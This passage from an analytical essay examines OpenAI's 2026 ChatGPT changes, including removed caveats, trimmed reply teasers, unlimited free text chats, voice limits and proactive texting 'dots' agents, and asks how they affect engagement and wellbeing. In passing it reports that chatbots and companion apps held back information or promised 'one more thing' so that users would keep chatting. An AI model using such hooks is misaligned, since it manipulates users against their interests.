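| September 9 | New daily voice limits | Lowers for some | Three hours on cheaper paid plans |
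| October 28 | Dots can text users first | Raises | Adults only |

Cutting caveats, as OpenAI did on March 3, saves people time. But caveats also interrupt the conversation and give people a chance to stop, so cutting them may make conversations longer.

Thirteen days later, and five weeks after the ads began, OpenAI reduced the teasers at the end of replies, giving "If you want…" and "I can tell you these three things that…" as examples. The first can be an ordinary offer of help, but the second holds back information to make the user ask for it, much as the companions did when they promised one more thing to users who said goodbye. A company trying only to increase the number of messages would have kept the teasers.

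OpenAI didn't publish how common teasers were before or after the update, or explain why the model had been using them. Training on users' reactions could have produced them unintentionally. Anyone could check whether teasers have returned by asking each new model the same few hundred questions and counting the replies that end with one.

### Unlimited text chats

The largest change for free users came in August, when OpenAI moved them to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the following week removed their limit on text messages. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) described this as expanding access. In an internal test on medical, legal and financial questions, Luna's answers were about 62% less likely to contain a factual error than those of the model it replaced, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

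OpenAI set the old limit to control costs, not to protect wellbeing, so removing it wasn't a case of competition weakening a wellbeing feature. The limit may not have ended many conversations, because in July ChatGPT was still moving users who reached the limit on its main fast model to a smaller one. But it did give heavy users a reason to pause. After August, the only thing left to interrupt a free user who chatted all night was a reminder they could dismiss.

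Ads helped make the change possible. In January OpenAI had said that ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits. Free users can still turn the ads off, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free* reported in mid-August that doing so meant lower usage limits and perhaps fewer features. Free users therefore have to see ads to get unlimited messages, which links OpenAI's revenue to how much they use ChatGPT in a way that a flat subscription does not.

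OpenAI kept limits on features that cost it more to run. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*, noted that image generation and voice were still limited. Text chats also remained subject to "abuse guardrails", a term that seems to refer to automated or shared accounts more than to a lonely person chatting all night.

OpenAI did add protections for teenagers that month, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. The company shows no ads to users it believes are minors, so a teenager's extra messages cost it money and bring in no revenue. It might still want teenagers to get into the habit of using ChatGPT, since they will become adults who see ads or pay for it.

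OpenAI could have paired unlimited chat with a limit for adults too, such as a ten-minute wait after three hours of chatting. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that limits people can't override immediately reduce use, at least among people who want them. A compulsory wait would annoy many others, including someone working through a long tax problem, so OpenAI might reasonably have offered it as an optional setting.

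### Limits on voice

In August OpenAI also changed how voice conversations run when the app is in the background. When the user seems to have left, ChatGPT asks whether they are still there and ends the session if they don't answer. This mainly saves OpenAI money on sessions nobody is using, since someone who is emotionally reliant on ChatGPT will answer and continue the conversation.

The daily voice limits introduced in September come closer to restricting heavy use. Subscribers to Go and the $20 Plus plan get up to three hours a day. Plus subscribers who reach the limit no longer switch to a smaller voice model, so they have to stop or switch to typing. But the $100 plan allows 15 hours and the $200 plan has no limit, which suggests that the limits aren't meant to protect users.

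By contrast, OpenAI kept safety routing during another simplification in September. It stopped automatically moving Plus and Pro users from its fast model to its reasoning model, but retained the ability to switch models for safety. Some subscribers had attacked this protection a year earlier, and OpenAI could easily have removed it along with the rest.

### Assistants that write first

Before 2026, ChatGPT mostly did nothing until people opened it. In August, some paying users began to see personalised suggestions for what to ask, based on their past conversations and connected apps. Scheduled tasks go further by giving people a reason to return. A free user can ask for a daily news summary, for example, and then has a reason to come back every day. Users still have to open the app to see the suggestions, and they set up the tasks themselves.

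On September 29 OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working between conversations. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own. On October 28 OpenAI began letting some American subscribers text with their dots. OpenAI wrote that a dot would also text "proactively with updates that may be relevant for you".

A text can save the user time. If a dot is looking for a flat and finds one, the user will want to know at once, and without the message she might open ChatGPT ten times a day to check. But a dot that texts when something "may be relevant" can send many more messages than one that texts only when it has "finished the job". Its texts also arrive among messages from friends and family. And because the dot shares its memory with the ChatGPT app, it could follow up on things the user mentioned there.

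The release note doesn't mention a maximum number of texts, quiet hours or a rule for unanswered texts. Meta's companions had to stop sending unprompted messages after the user ignored one. Quiet hours would be simple to add, because OpenAI had made ChatGPT better at recognizing users' local time in August. The main protection is that dots are only for adults. The price also keeps the number of users small, because texting began with subscribers to Pro, which costs at least $100 a month.

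These subscribers see no ads, so OpenAI earns nothing extra when they reply. It gains if they find the dot useful enough to renew. OpenAI's incentive will change if it offers dots to free users, because each text could then bring someone back to an app that shows ads. Sending fewer texts might still benefit OpenAI in the long run, as cutting notifications did for Facebook.

### The shift towards work

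Meanwhile, OpenAI was putting much of its effort into products for finishing tasks. In March it promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking as needing "less back and forth". In July it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that researches a subject, uses connected apps and produces finished documents or spreadsheets. On the same day it began retiring group chats, a feature that had made ChatGPT more like a social app.

OpenAI's prices show that it expects people to pay for Work and its coding agent, Codex. Text conversation is now free and unlimited, while the amount of Work and Codex people can use depends on their plan. In September the company introduced a $500-a-month subscription with the largest allowance, and a month later it doubled that allowance.

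A company that sells its agents' work still has an incentive to increase use. OpenAI, for example, earns more when its agents do more, because customers who exhaust their allowance can buy credits. But a manager who pays for an agent can compare the bill with the finished spreadsheet, and would soon object if the agent flattered her or dragged out the job. Someone who talks to a chatbot because she is lonely has no finished product to judge it by.

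Refusing ads costs Anthropic less because it depends on business customers. OpenAI's effort to win business customers probably helped to stop the erotic version of ChatGPT. If work products become their main source of revenue, both companies could afford to protect heavy users of casual chat even if some of them left as a result.

But OpenAI still needs casual users even as it shifts towards work. They bring in ad revenue, which tripled between August and early December by the company's own figures, and many future subscribers first try ChatGPT through free conversation. Companies that depend mainly on companionship, such as the makers of Replika and Chai, have no comparable business customers, so the shift towards work does little for their users.
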